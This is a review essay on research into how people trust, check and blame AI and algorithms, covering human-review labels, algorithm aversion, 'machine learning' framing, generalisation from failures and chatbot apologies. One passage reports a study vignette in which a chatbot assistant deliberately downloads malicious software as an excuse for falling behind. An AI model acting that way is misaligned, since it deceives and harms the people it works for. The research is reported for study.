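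The closest behavioural evidence comes from people checking each other's work. Cymek describes a laboratory study in which the second person to check a document spent less time on it and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable. This did not happen when the first checker was less reliable, which suggests that people were responding to the quality of their partner's work and not simply to the presence of another checker. But these co-workers could see how good their partner was, while a patient who reads "reviewed by your doctor" can't see what share of errors the doctor catches.

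In Nahar and colleagues' study, readers finished sooner when the comments were labeled as human-led. But those labels described who had written the comments, and the readers could not look anything up.

Students have reacted differently to being told that a person checked AI-generated material. In 2024/25, a UK university gave first-year economics students AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) reports interviews and feedback from 36 of them. One student had been listening for mistakes but relaxed after seeing the label. Another became more critical of the material's depth, though not of its accuracy. Several trusted the label because they knew the tutor who had checked the material, so naming a patient's own doctor may be more reassuring than mentioning an unnamed specialist.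 The study did not measure how much students checked the material themselves.

If these students did check less, they may have been right to, because the tutor compared every item with the course materials, spent about half an hour on each weekly set and rejected unsatisfactory drafts. In the half of the course with the new materials, the share of marks below 60% fell from 23.5% to 10.6%, while in the other half it rose from 7.1% to 18.8%. This is encouraging, but no group received the same materials unchecked, so the improvement could have come from the extra podcasts and quizzes rather than the tutor's checking.

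*Usable Is Not Enough* adds evidence about attitudes from 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering. In October and November 2025, they spent about 15 minutes using CoSLR, the study's literature-review system, which required users to approve each stage. They were then asked how far they trusted its generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

Trust in the system's unchecked output averaged 3.02 out of 5, with 35% giving a high rating of 4 or 5 and 30% a low one. People who expected the system to save more time tended to trust that output more (ρ = 0.30). Overall, 70% wanted more opportunities to intervene manually.

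The researchers warn that the high ratings don't prove a third of users would skip verification. The ratings measure an attitude, and some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the compulsory approvals. No one assessed the accuracy of CoSLR's summaries, so the study can't show whether 3.02 reflected too much trust or too little. It does show that people can have considerable trust in unchecked output even when approval is compulsory, which is a reason to test what they do at approval checkpoints.

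### When a weak reviewer makes things worse

Without a direct measurement, an example can show how much a drop in users' checking would matter. Suppose a tool errs on 10% of its outputs, and users check 80% of the outputs and catch half the errors in those they check. They then catch 40% of all errors, and 6% of outputs have an error that users miss.

The company adds a reviewer who catches 20% of the errors, which leaves errors in 8% of outputs. If users kept checking as before, errors in 4.8% of outputs would get through. But suppose the label reassures them and they check only 30% of outputs. They then catch 15% of the remaining errors, and errors in 6.8% of outputs get through, which is more than before the company added the reviewer.

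In general, the share of outputs that get through with an error is

*e* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c* × *d*)

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *r* the reviewer's catch rate, *c* the share of outputs that users check and *d* the share of errors they catch when they do. The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, of which the tool gets 100 wrong.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Outputs users check | Errors that get through |
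|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 80% | 60 |
| 20% | 80% | 48 |
| 20% | 30% | 68 |
| 25% | 30% | 64 |
| 33% | 30% | 57 |
| 90% | 30% | 8.5 |

Once users have relaxed, review helps only if the reviewer catches more than about 29% of errors, because (1 − *r*) × 0.85 must be less than 0.60. The tool's error rate cancels out, so the threshold is the same however accurate the tool is. The doctors in Biro's simulation caught about a quarter to a third of errors, so under these assumptions their review could do slight net harm or slight net good.

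The fall from 80% to 30% is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. With the 20% reviewer, users could cut their checking to 50% of outputs before the benefit disappeared. Checking less also saves them some work, which could be worth a few more minor errors.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer and users catch errors independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose instead that half the errors are obvious and half are subtle. Users catch every obvious error they check but no subtle ones, and the reviewer also catches only obvious ones. Without a reviewer, 60 errors per 1,000 outputs still get through. But the reviewer removes errors that users might have found themselves, so the threshold rises from 29% to about 36%, above the range for Biro's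 doctors.

A reviewer helps far more by catching subtle errors that patients would miss, and this is the main reason to want a doctor. Many patients can't recognise a wrong dose, even on close reading. If 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, and users check 80% of the outputs but notice only 5% of the errors in those they check, 96 errors get through without a reviewer. With a reviewer who catches 20% of errors, about 79 get through even if users then check only 30% of outputs, because their own checks caught so few errors. A patient who would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist has more to lose by relying on the doctor's review and skipping the call.

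## Mistakes presented as something an algorithm can learn from

Users will notice some of the errors that reviewers miss, and what they do next depends partly on what they think the error means. They may see it as correctable, meaning that the system, its makers or they themselves can fix it, or as systemic, meaning that it is a sign of a lasting fault. A visitor who catches the pharmacy's website giving a wrong dose might keep using it if the error looks correctable and stop if it looks systemic. Either reaction could be sensible, depending on how often the website is wrong and whether anyone fixes the errors.

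### After people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They used facts such as test scores, interview quality and work experience to predict how well real past students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

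One group of participants began with 15 practice predictions and learned the right answer after each. A second group saw the model's predictions and the right answers, a third saw how both they and the model performed, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus of up to $10.

The model was the better choice for every group, since its predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model and another person, and when they ranked US states by airline passengers, a task where the model's error was about half theirs.

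| Choice | Average error, model | Average error, human | Drop in choosing the model after seeing both | The same drop among people who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or self, students | 22.1 | 26.6 | 41 points | 33 points |
| Model or self, airline passengers | 4.5 | 8.9 | 13 points | 10 points (within chance) |
| Model or self, airline passengers (larger repeat) | 4.3 | 8.3 | 16 points | 12 points |
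| Model or another person, students | 22.0 | 26.6 | 24 points | 17 points |

The drops compare people who saw both performances with people who never saw the model's. They are estimates calculated from the paper's chi-squared tests, assuming about half the participants chose the model. If the true share was nearer a third or two-thirds, the drops would be slightly smaller.

People who saw a human forecaster make larger errors than the model were not significantly less likely to choose the human. People also did not have to think the model was worse to abandon it. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

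### A lapse or a permanent flaw

A common explanation is that people see a person's mistake as a lapse but expect an algorithm to repeat its mistakes because they think it can't learn from them. Consistent with this, participants in studies by Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, though they rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes. The researchers treated these ratings as exploratory, however, and did not test whether they explained participants' choices.

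Disappointment may have contributed, but it doesn't easily explain by itself why only the model lost favour. Airline participants who had skipped the practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states perfectly, and it placed 6. But they also expected to place about 17 themselves and placed about 2.

Participants were right that the model could not learn from its errors, because it was a fixed formula, but the humans barely improved either. In the second experiment, every participant made 15 practice predictions with feedback, and their average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles during practice to 28.6 afterwards. Many participants therefore preferred a human forecaster, who could in principle improve but hardly did, to a model that was already more accurate.

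### Watching an adviser improve

If people avoid algorithms because they think the errors are permanent, watching one improve should make them more willing to use it. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Watch Me Improve* with 452 American crowdworkers, who imagined managing a call centre and estimated how many calls would come in on a given day. They completed eight practice rounds, then a ninth that affected their pay. In the ninth, they made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The adviser was either an "industry expert" or "prediction software", and both gave identical numbers.

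The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 (or 100%) that they adopted it completely.

Some participants first saw the adviser in the ninth round, while others watched it throughout the practice. For half of those who watched, its errors stayed around 5.5%, and for the other half they fell from 12.0% to 4.5%. The improving adviser had a higher average error than the steady one, at 6.3%, and did no better in the last practice round, so neither its overall record nor its latest result was a reason to prefer it.

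| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight on the expert | Weight on the software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Steady errors | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Falling errors | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Steady errors sharply reduced reliance on the software, and falling errors restored most of it. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between expert and software after steady errors is only borderline significant (p < 0.1), and the gaps in the other two rows could be due to chance. Berger and colleagues found no general dislike of software and recommend reserving the term "algorithm aversion" for the drop in reliance after people become familiar with its errors.

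We can make a rough estimate of whether the improving software deserved the extra weight. In a pretest, people's own estimates were off by 5.5% on average. Someone with two equally accurate estimates does best to average them, which means a weight of 50%. If the improving adviser's error was by then about 4.5%, and its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, the best weight would be about

5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²) ≈ 60%

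By this standard, participants gave slightly too little weight to the steady software, about the right amount to the improving software, and too much to the steady expert. The 74.6% for software that nobody had seen perform also looks too high. Weights varied a lot between people, so these comparisons are tentative, but they suggest that watching the software improve brought reliance closer to the right level.

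### Describing improvement, or only naming it

Few users get to watch a tool for eight rounds with the right answers beside it, so a company would have to tell them that the tool has improved. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) tested this approach in seven preregistered studies.

In one study, participants read that a psychologist or an algorithm had got 80% of personality assessments right and 20% wrong. They trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 out of 7, against 4.62) and thought the psychologist much more capable of learning from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48). In the next study, some participants read a longer record, which showed 60% right in the first three months, 70% in the first six and 80% in the first year. This raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00, level with trust in the psychologist. Trust in the psychologist did not change,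 presumably because people already assumed that a psychologist learns.

Reich and colleagues then asked 300 people to choose between a psychologist's and an algorithm's assessment of another participant. Participants believed picking the accurate assessment would enter them in a lottery for $1. They learned nothing about the psychologist's record.

| What participants read about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
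|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| Right 80% of the time | 50.5% |
| Right 80% of the time over the year, with the earlier, lower figures | 66.3% |

About 60% of the total rise came from stating the accuracy, and the rest from showing improvement. The plain accuracy figure has an advantage for calibrating trust, because a low figure would presumably put people off a bad tool.

If the algorithm made assessments at a steady rate, the longer record also implied that it was right about 90% of the time in the second half of the year, since it was right 70% of the time in the first half and 80% overall. A participant who noticed this had a good reason to prefer it to an algorithm with a flat 80%. The extra trust may therefore reflect a sensible inference about accuracy as well as a new belief about learning.

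Calling an algorithm "machine learning" can increase trust in it without adding information about its performance. In a study of online dating, every adviser had made good matches 85% of the time. Trust averaged 4.47 for a "traditional analytical algorithm" and 5.05 for a "machine learning algorithm" that was described as learning from each mistake. "Traditional" may have sounded outdated, so the researchers dropped the word in their next study. They asked 200 people either to estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or to leave it to an algorithm, with a possible 10-cent bonus for accuracy. The algorithm was chosen by 43.6% of people when it was called an "algorithm" and by 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm".

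In the art study, a change of name raised reliance by 23 percentage points, even though participants didn't know how often either algorithm was right. They might have been right to assume that machine learning works better than an unspecified method. But a company could use the same label for a poor system, and these participants could not have told the difference.

Reich and colleagues' last study, with 800 participants, used a weaker record. An online gallery's algorithm had picked works that sold 65% of the time, up from 55% two years earlier. Participants rated their preference from 0 (human curator) to 100 (algorithm), with 50 meaning no preference. The improving record raised the average from 41 to 48, a modest effect that left people leaning slightly towards the curator.

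Describing a system as machine learning can also make people's reactions worse, as it did in the research on product failures covered in the next section. The choice of noun matters too. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which participants preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot".

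*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports the most encouraging result for calibration. In its five studies, 1,167 participants were paid according to their decisions on financial or health-related tasks. They used algorithms with a "learning" label more than algorithms without one, and their use of the labelled algorithms rose faster as the accuracy of the advice improved beyond a threshold.

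Reliance should rise with accuracy, so a steeper rise is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the label protects people from bad algorithms. A label could increase use of every algorithm, especially the accurate ones, and still lead people to accept more wrong answers from the inaccurate ones. To improve calibration for both accurate and inaccurate algorithms, it would have to avoid increasing use of the inaccurate ones.

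The label may be unnecessary when people are given measured accuracy. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025) examined how feedback affects people's choices between human and algorithmic forecasts and found that guidance on how accurate each kind was could eliminate the effect.

### Letting users make the correction

Users may also be able to correct an algorithm's errors themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied this case. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

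When participants could not change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use them. That share was 73% among participants who could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions, and 76% among those who could adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles. This last group adjusted the predictions by only 4.7 percentiles on average.

People with either option made more accurate predictions than those who could not adjust the model, because more of them used it. Their adjustments did not necessarily improve the forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often made an algorithm's forecasts worse by changing them, which is a reason to keep the permitted changes small.

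In a later experiment in the same paper, the size of the permitted change made no difference to how many people used the model. People seem to care more about having some control than about having enough to fix mistakes. If fixing mistakes were their reason for wanting control, they should have preferred a larger limit, because a change of 10 percentiles can't correct a prediction that is wrong by 40.

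Being able to adjust the model's predictions also helped people stay confident in it after seeing it err. This helped them because the model predicted better than they did. The experiments did not offer a bad model, but a preference for adjustable models that doesn't depend on how much users can change gives them little protection from one. A tool that allows only small changes might make people comfortable using it while preventing them from correcting its worst errors.

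### Explaining why errors happen

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) studied how knowing why a tool might fail affects people's trust in it. Participants looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated detector. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the increase was unwarranted.

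An explanation can make an error seem normal without making the next one easier to spot. Suppose the pharmacy's website says that its AI sometimes makes mistakes because it predicts likely words. That applies equally to every answer, so a visitor who finds it reassuring will accept more right answers and more wrong ones. A note that the AI has no information on medicines approved since June is more useful, because visitors then know which answers to doubt. An explanation works if it helps people predict when the tool will fail, and a general rise in trust doesn't show that it does.

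### Whether the aversion lasts

Many of these experiments measure a single decision, but people who use a tool repeatedly may get over a bad first impression. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had participants forecast a river's level ten times to decide how high to stack sandbags. The advice they received was labeled as coming from either an algorithm or an expert, again with identical numbers. The first piece of advice was bad, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. The other nine pieces were good.

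Among the 87 people analysed, the algorithm lost about as much influence as the expert after the bad advice. The estimated difference was under one percentage point of weight, but its 95% interval runs from about −26 to +28, so the study could easily have missed a substantial aversion to the algorithm. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice rose by 28 points more than the weight they gave the expert's (p < 0.1), or 32 points more after adjusting for their initial expectations (p < 0.05).

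The screen also displayed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have shown participants that the terrible forecast was unusual. If so, they had better information about the adviser than participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' work, and the experiment does little to contradict those earlier findings.

Other studies of repeated use found similar results. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked people to forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. With feedback after each round and money at stake, participants became more realistic about their own ability and used the algorithm more. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) found that people used inaccurate algorithms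 less than inaccurate humans, but this difference faded over time.

A fading penalty is welcome when the algorithm is good, but when it is inaccurate, people may be forgetting something useful. Experience can also teach people to favour the wrong adviser. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies in which 1,351 participants chose repeatedly between lotteries with unknown odds. They learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, steered them to the option that was better most of the time, even when that option was worse on average. This often reversed their initial preference.

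That lesson is dangerous where errors are rare and serious. Most users would learn from experience to trust an AI that answered 99 everyday questions about medicines slightly better than a pharmacist but got one dangerous drug interaction wrong.

People also don't always start out averse to algorithms. In two experiments reported in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants were willing to pay more for an algorithm's stock forecasts than for those of financial experts or peers. They relied on the algorithm as heavily as on the experts, although its forecasts were no better than the alternatives. For people like these, a label saying the algorithm can learn would increase confidence that was already too high.

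### When a language model learns from a mistake

Reich and colleagues argue that nearly all algorithms on the market keep updating, so companies can fairly call them machine learning algorithms. The name is accurate for a language model, because machine learning produced it. But the description in their dating study also said that "with each mistake, the algorithm learns more," and a language model often doesn't learn from the errors its users encounter.

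Berger and colleagues distinguish training before a system is deployed from learning that continues afterwards. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers usually leave the weights fixed until they release a new version. Until then, a correction can still improve later answers, but often only for some users and for a limited time.

| What happens after a user points out a mistake | Who may get a better answer |
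|---|---|
| The model uses the correction in the same conversation | That user, until the conversation ends |
| The product saves a note for later conversations | That user, whenever the product retrieves the note |
| Staff fix the documents or instructions that the model works from | Anyone who asks that service about the same matter |
| The developer uses such reports to train a new version | Possibly everyone, after the release |

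None of these guarantees that the error is gone. The system may not retrieve a saved note when the user words the question differently, and a new version can answer one question better and another worse. Berger and colleagues scripted their adviser to improve in every round, but they point out that real machine learning can temporarily become less accurate.

A false claim of learning does not always lead to worse decisions. Suppose that it raises the share of people who use a tool by *d* percentage points, that the tool is right with probability *a*, and that whatever they would have used instead is right with probability *h*. The share of correct outcomes then changes by

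*d* × (*a* − *h*)

In Reich and colleagues' choice study, the improving record raised the share of people who chose the algorithm by 16 points. If a false claim of improvement had the same effect for a tool that is right 80% of the time, the result would depend on whom people would otherwise have consulted. The claim would raise the share of correct outcomes by 1.6 points if that person is right 70% of the time, and lower it by 1.6 points if that person is right 90% of the time. Whether the tool learns doesn't affect this calculation. Users benefit if the tool was already more accurate than the alternative, but the claim doesn't help them find out whether it was.

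The harm grows when people keep using the tool, because they expect it to make fewer errors over time and see less reason to check. Feedback could correct that expectation in the experiments on repeated use, but visitors to a health website rarely get feedback.

Suppose a visitor notices that the pharmacy's AI has wrongly approved taking a painkiller with a blood pressure tablet. They point this out, and the AI replies with an apology and the right answer. A month later they ask again in a new conversation, and the model, which has the same weights and no record of the exchange, makes the same mistake. If they believe the AI learned from their correction, they might not check the answer, even though they have already seen it get this question wrong. They would have checked if they had thought the fault was permanent.

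## Failures blamed on AI as a whole, and promises of human supervision

People who decide that a pharmacy's AI has a permanent fault may also stop trusting the chatbot on their hospital's website. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examined how far people generalise from one AI failure. Its 13 preregistered studies of public services, all completed before ChatGPT's release, compared how 3,724 people reacted to failures by algorithms and by human officials.

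### From one failed algorithm to the next

In the first study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after Arkansas recalculated her hours. Some read that an algorithm did the calculation, and others read that a person did. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get disability benefits wrong in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Further studies used other failures and groups of people.

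| Failure in the news story | Participants | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care hours, Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Benefit payments, UK | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud accusations, Michigan | 202 from technology fields | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, Michigan | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

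The gap is modest but consistent, and people from technology fields showed it as much as the general public did. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to people seeing algorithms as an out-group, a group they don't belong to, and tending to think that members of an out-group are all alike. In the fourth study, participants rated algorithms as much more similar to one another than they rated people doing the same job (5.60 against 4.46). This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap, while scores on a 16-question test about AI made no detectable difference.

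Participants rated this similarity only after predicting the next failure, so they may have been justifying their prediction. The next experiment, with 403 people, gives better evidence. Some participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. They rated another algorithm's chance of failing at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who did not read this. The rating for humans was 4.45, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. So beliefs about similarity seem to matter. The out-group part of the explanation is less certain, because people could simply assume that state agencies buy similar software.

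*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found a less clear difference between AI and humans when the failure was moral. In the first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or human office assistant that either followed normal procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The sabotage raised expectations of immoral behaviour by 1.19 points out of 7 for chatbot assistants in general, and by 0.82 for human assistants in general. The paper reports no asymmetry, but the difference was in the same direction as Longoni's and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). In a second experiment, with 684 people, one AI's misconduct lowered opinions of all AIs, while one human's did not lower opinions of all humans.

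Generalising can also discourage people from seeking services they need. In three of Longoni and colleagues' studies, participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person. Those who read about an algorithm were less willing to apply for benefits or consumer protection from an agency that used one than the others were to apply to an agency that used a person. The gaps ranged from 0.5 to 1 point out of 7. Someone who doesn't apply for disability benefits they need because another state's software failed may lose far more than they would from a calculation error.

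### When the same fault is likely elsewhere

The paper's experiments don't establish its subtitle's claim that people "overgeneralize". None of the studies had a group that hadn't read about a failure, so they can't show how far the news moved expectations. The researchers also didn't work out how far it should have moved them. They point out that US agencies build their own systems or hire various contractors, which is a fair reason to doubt that a fault in Arkansas also exists in Kentucky, but only if the systems are different.

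Many chatbots with different names run on the same underlying language model. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot wrongly approves a combination of medicines, and that 5% of medical chatbots would make this mistake. If *s* is the probability that the fault lies in a model the hospital's chatbot also uses, the chance that the hospital's chatbot makes the same mistake is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05

If the pharmacy's AI had copied the mistake from an outdated leaflet on the pharmacy's own server, *s* is 0 and the chance stays at 5%. It rises to 52.5% if *s* is one half, and to 100% if the fault is certainly in a shared model. The 100% figure is an upper limit, because the hospital may have added documents or checks that correct the model. A visitor who distrusts both chatbots could still be reasoning well, but a chatbot's name and logo seldom show which model it runs on, and a news story about "an AI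 error" may not give the cause.

Even within one system, a mistake on one task may be poor evidence of how the system will perform on another. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which people inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. A person who can't count the letters in a word probably can't explain a drug interaction either, but that inference is much weaker for a language model.

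In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. The 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy was fixed at a different level for each. When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires.

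Participants acted on these beliefs, accepting more of the AI's outputs when they thought it was accurate. The carryover also works in both directions, so users may avoid an AI that plans travel well because it makes grammar mistakes, or trust one that plans travel badly because its grammar is excellent. Biswas and colleagues would expect a rational user to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict for a real language model, because its abilities may be partly correlated, though no user can know how strongly.

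### Who gets the blame

People can expect more failures from AI and still be lenient towards the company that used it. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) studied attitudes towards brands after harmful errors. In a preliminary study, 403 people rated an investment company. When the company had lost its customers' money, it was rated 4.55 out of 7 if an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 if a financial manager had. Without a mistake, the ratings were close (5.55 and 5.31), so the leniency was specific to errors.

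Some of the studies also measured behaviour. After a computer lost the text that 177 students had typed, 64.3% of those whose error message blamed an algorithm agreed to do the task again, compared with 42.1% of those whose message blamed managers at the software company. In another study, people gave an average of 21 cents of their pay to charity through a retailer when its algorithm had written an offensive advertisement, compared with 8 cents when its managers had written it.

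Srinivasan and Abi argue that people ascribe less agency to algorithms, meaning less capacity to intend and act. People therefore hold an algorithm less responsible for an error, and the brand suffers less. A study of a car recall with 251 people supports each step, but this chain accounts for only about 0.13 of the 0.42-point difference in brand attitude. In the same regressions, however, among people who assigned equal responsibility, those who saw more agency in the source of the error liked the brand more, and this link was stronger than the one through blame. Something other than perceived agency must explain most of the leniency toward the brand.

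The advantage also disappeared when the algorithm had certain features. The table shows brand attitudes out of 7 after an error.

| Company and feature | Algorithm without the feature | Algorithm with the feature | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment company, algorithm named "Charles" | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Twitter, "machine learning" algorithm | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Fashion retailer, stylist interacts with customers | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.37 without, 3.48 with |
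| University, subjective judgement of applicants | 4.46 | 3.76 | 3.99 without, 4.28 with |

In the Twitter study, 310 people read that users had seen the wrong tweets in their timelines, some of them offensive. They judged Twitter 0.56 points less harshly when an ordinary algorithm was at fault than when employees were, but no less harshly when a machine learning algorithm was. In the university study, by contrast, people judged the university more harshly when an algorithm had marked down Asian-American applicants on traits such as courage and kindness than when employees had.

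Srinivasan and Abi argue that all four features make an algorithm seem more human and so more blameworthy. The Twitter results fit this poorly, because participants did not reliably see the machine learning algorithm's error as more human than the ordinary algorithm's (4.79 against 4.49, p = 0.18). They may have expected a system that learns from past data to avoid such errors. That expectation makes a learning label attractive at first but harmful once the algorithm fails.

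A customer service chatbot often has a human name, is built with machine learning and interacts with customers, and it may also give subjective advice. A company that uses one therefore shouldn't count on leniency. However, no study combined all four features, and the research predates today's chatbots. In the newer *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their actions at only 2.53 out of 7. Some said that chatbots are just code, and others pointed to the developers and users. Low blame for the chatbot doesn't protect the company if people blame the chatbot's developers instead.

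### Promising more supervision after a failure

After an algorithm fails, companies often announce that people will watch it more closely. Srinivasan and Abi tested such an announcement with 368 people, who read that Fiat Chrysler was recalling 4.8 million US vehicles because drivers might be unable to turn off the cruise control. Participants read that either a computer algorithm or employees were to blame. They then read that the company would increase either "managerial supervision" or "technological supervision" in its manufacturing processes, and that this would improve quality and reduce defects.

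The experiment had no group without a promise. The earlier recall study used almost the same story without the promise, so the table includes its results for a rough comparison.

| Who made the error | No promise (earlier study) | More technological supervision | More human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.59 | 4.71 | 4.13 |
| Employees | 4.17 | 4.15 | 4.63 |

After an algorithm's error, promising human supervision led to attitudes 0.58 points lower than promising technological supervision did (p = 0.02). After an employee's error, it led to attitudes 0.48 points higher, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Comparison with the earlier study suggests that promising human supervision of an algorithm led to attitudes 0.46 points lower than promising nothing, while promising technological supervision made little difference. But the two studies recruited different people at different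 times, and the 0.46-point gap is near the limit of what chance alone could produce.

In *When Algorithms Go Bad*, an American Marketing Association press release, Weingarden reports the researchers' advice that after an algorithm's error, managers should publicise technological supervision but not human supervision. Both the paper and the press release concede that human supervision may help to fix the algorithm. A company that followed the advice might therefore hide a measure that makes its product safer, and customers would lose information that could help them decide how much to rely on it.

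The advice also goes well beyond the evidence. People favoured the remedy that matched the cause, which was technology for an algorithm's error and managers for an employee's. A reader could reasonably doubt that more managers in a car factory would find a fault in cruise control software. Advice to name a remedy that addresses the cause would fit the results equally well, and it would not rule out human review of an AI's answers. The promises also barely changed what participants expected. Those who read about human supervision rated the likelihood of more of it at 5.41 out of 7, compared with 5.06 in the other group. It is surprising that this difference of 0.35 points produced a difference of 0.58 in attitudes, which is a reason to want a replication.

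Most importantly, the promise was to supervise a factory, not to review individual outputs. One of Longoni and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that kind of review. Its 304 participants read that disability benefits had been miscalculated in Michigan, then rated how likely miscalculations were in Ohio.

| Source of Michigan's errors | Who would decide in Ohio | Expected to err (out of 7) |
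|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Another algorithm | 5.39 |
| Person | Another person | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | A person, after an algorithm's first calculation | 4.30 |

Giving a person the final say lowered the expectation of errors by more than a point, to about the level for a person alone. This does not directly contradict the car study, because the human decision-maker was part of a new system in another state, not a repair announced by the organisation that had failed, and participants rated the risk of errors, not their attitude to a brand. But this result is more relevant to a company considering review of each output, and it gives some support for mentioning the reviewer.

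However, participants did not know what share of errors the person in Ohio would catch. If that person catches only about a quarter, as may be true of doctors who check AI-drafted messages, a fall from 5.39 to 4.30 could easily be too large.

### Apologies, explanations and broken promises

Language models can also respond to their own mistakes, and they apologise readily. Ashktorab and colleagues showed participants three chatbot errors: a booking time in the wrong time zone, an invented citation, and a suggestion that a woman who liked problem-solving consider nursing or teaching. For each error, participants compared a bare "I'm sorry" with an apology that explained the cause and one that expressed sympathy. Every apology came with the same successful correction.

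Participants generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy for the biased career advice and had no clear preference for the invented citation. They were also more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the bias or the invented citation. This seems sensible, since confusing time zones is a narrow fault, while a chatbot that invents one source could invent another on any subject.

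The apology that mentioned time zones also showed users which bookings to check, while the one for the invented citation gave a reason that applies to everything the chatbot writes. But the study measured which apology people liked, not whether they checked the next answer more carefully, and it had no group without an apology.

More evidence on repeated failures comes from studies of robots. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), research on apologies, denials, promises and explanations has produced mixed results, and in experiments with several failures none of them restored trust to its earlier level. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not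 responded to its first failure.

Announcing human supervision also makes a promise, which will soon appear broken if the reviewer misses most errors. Suppose 4% of the pharmacy's answers are wrong, and after a scandal it hires a specialist who catches 30% of the errors, leaving 2.8% of answers wrong. If each visitor asks 20 questions, the share who receive at least one wrong answer falls from about 56% to 43%. Those 43% could still find an error after the pharmacy had promised to prevent them. The pharmacy could more easily keep a promise to have a specialist read every answer than a promise of no more mistakes.

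### Blaming the company and still using the tool

People's attitudes toward a brand are weak evidence of whether they will later rely on its products. A driver can be furious with Fiat Chrysler and still use its cruise control, or forgive the company and stop using it. Even the students who agreed to retype their text showed patience with the software company, not trust in an answer that might be wrong.

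Many people keep using language models after a serious error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their experiences with invented or false answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Two participants said they now used the models less. Some of those who lost trust learned of such errors only when the survey showed them an example, so experienced users may react less strongly.

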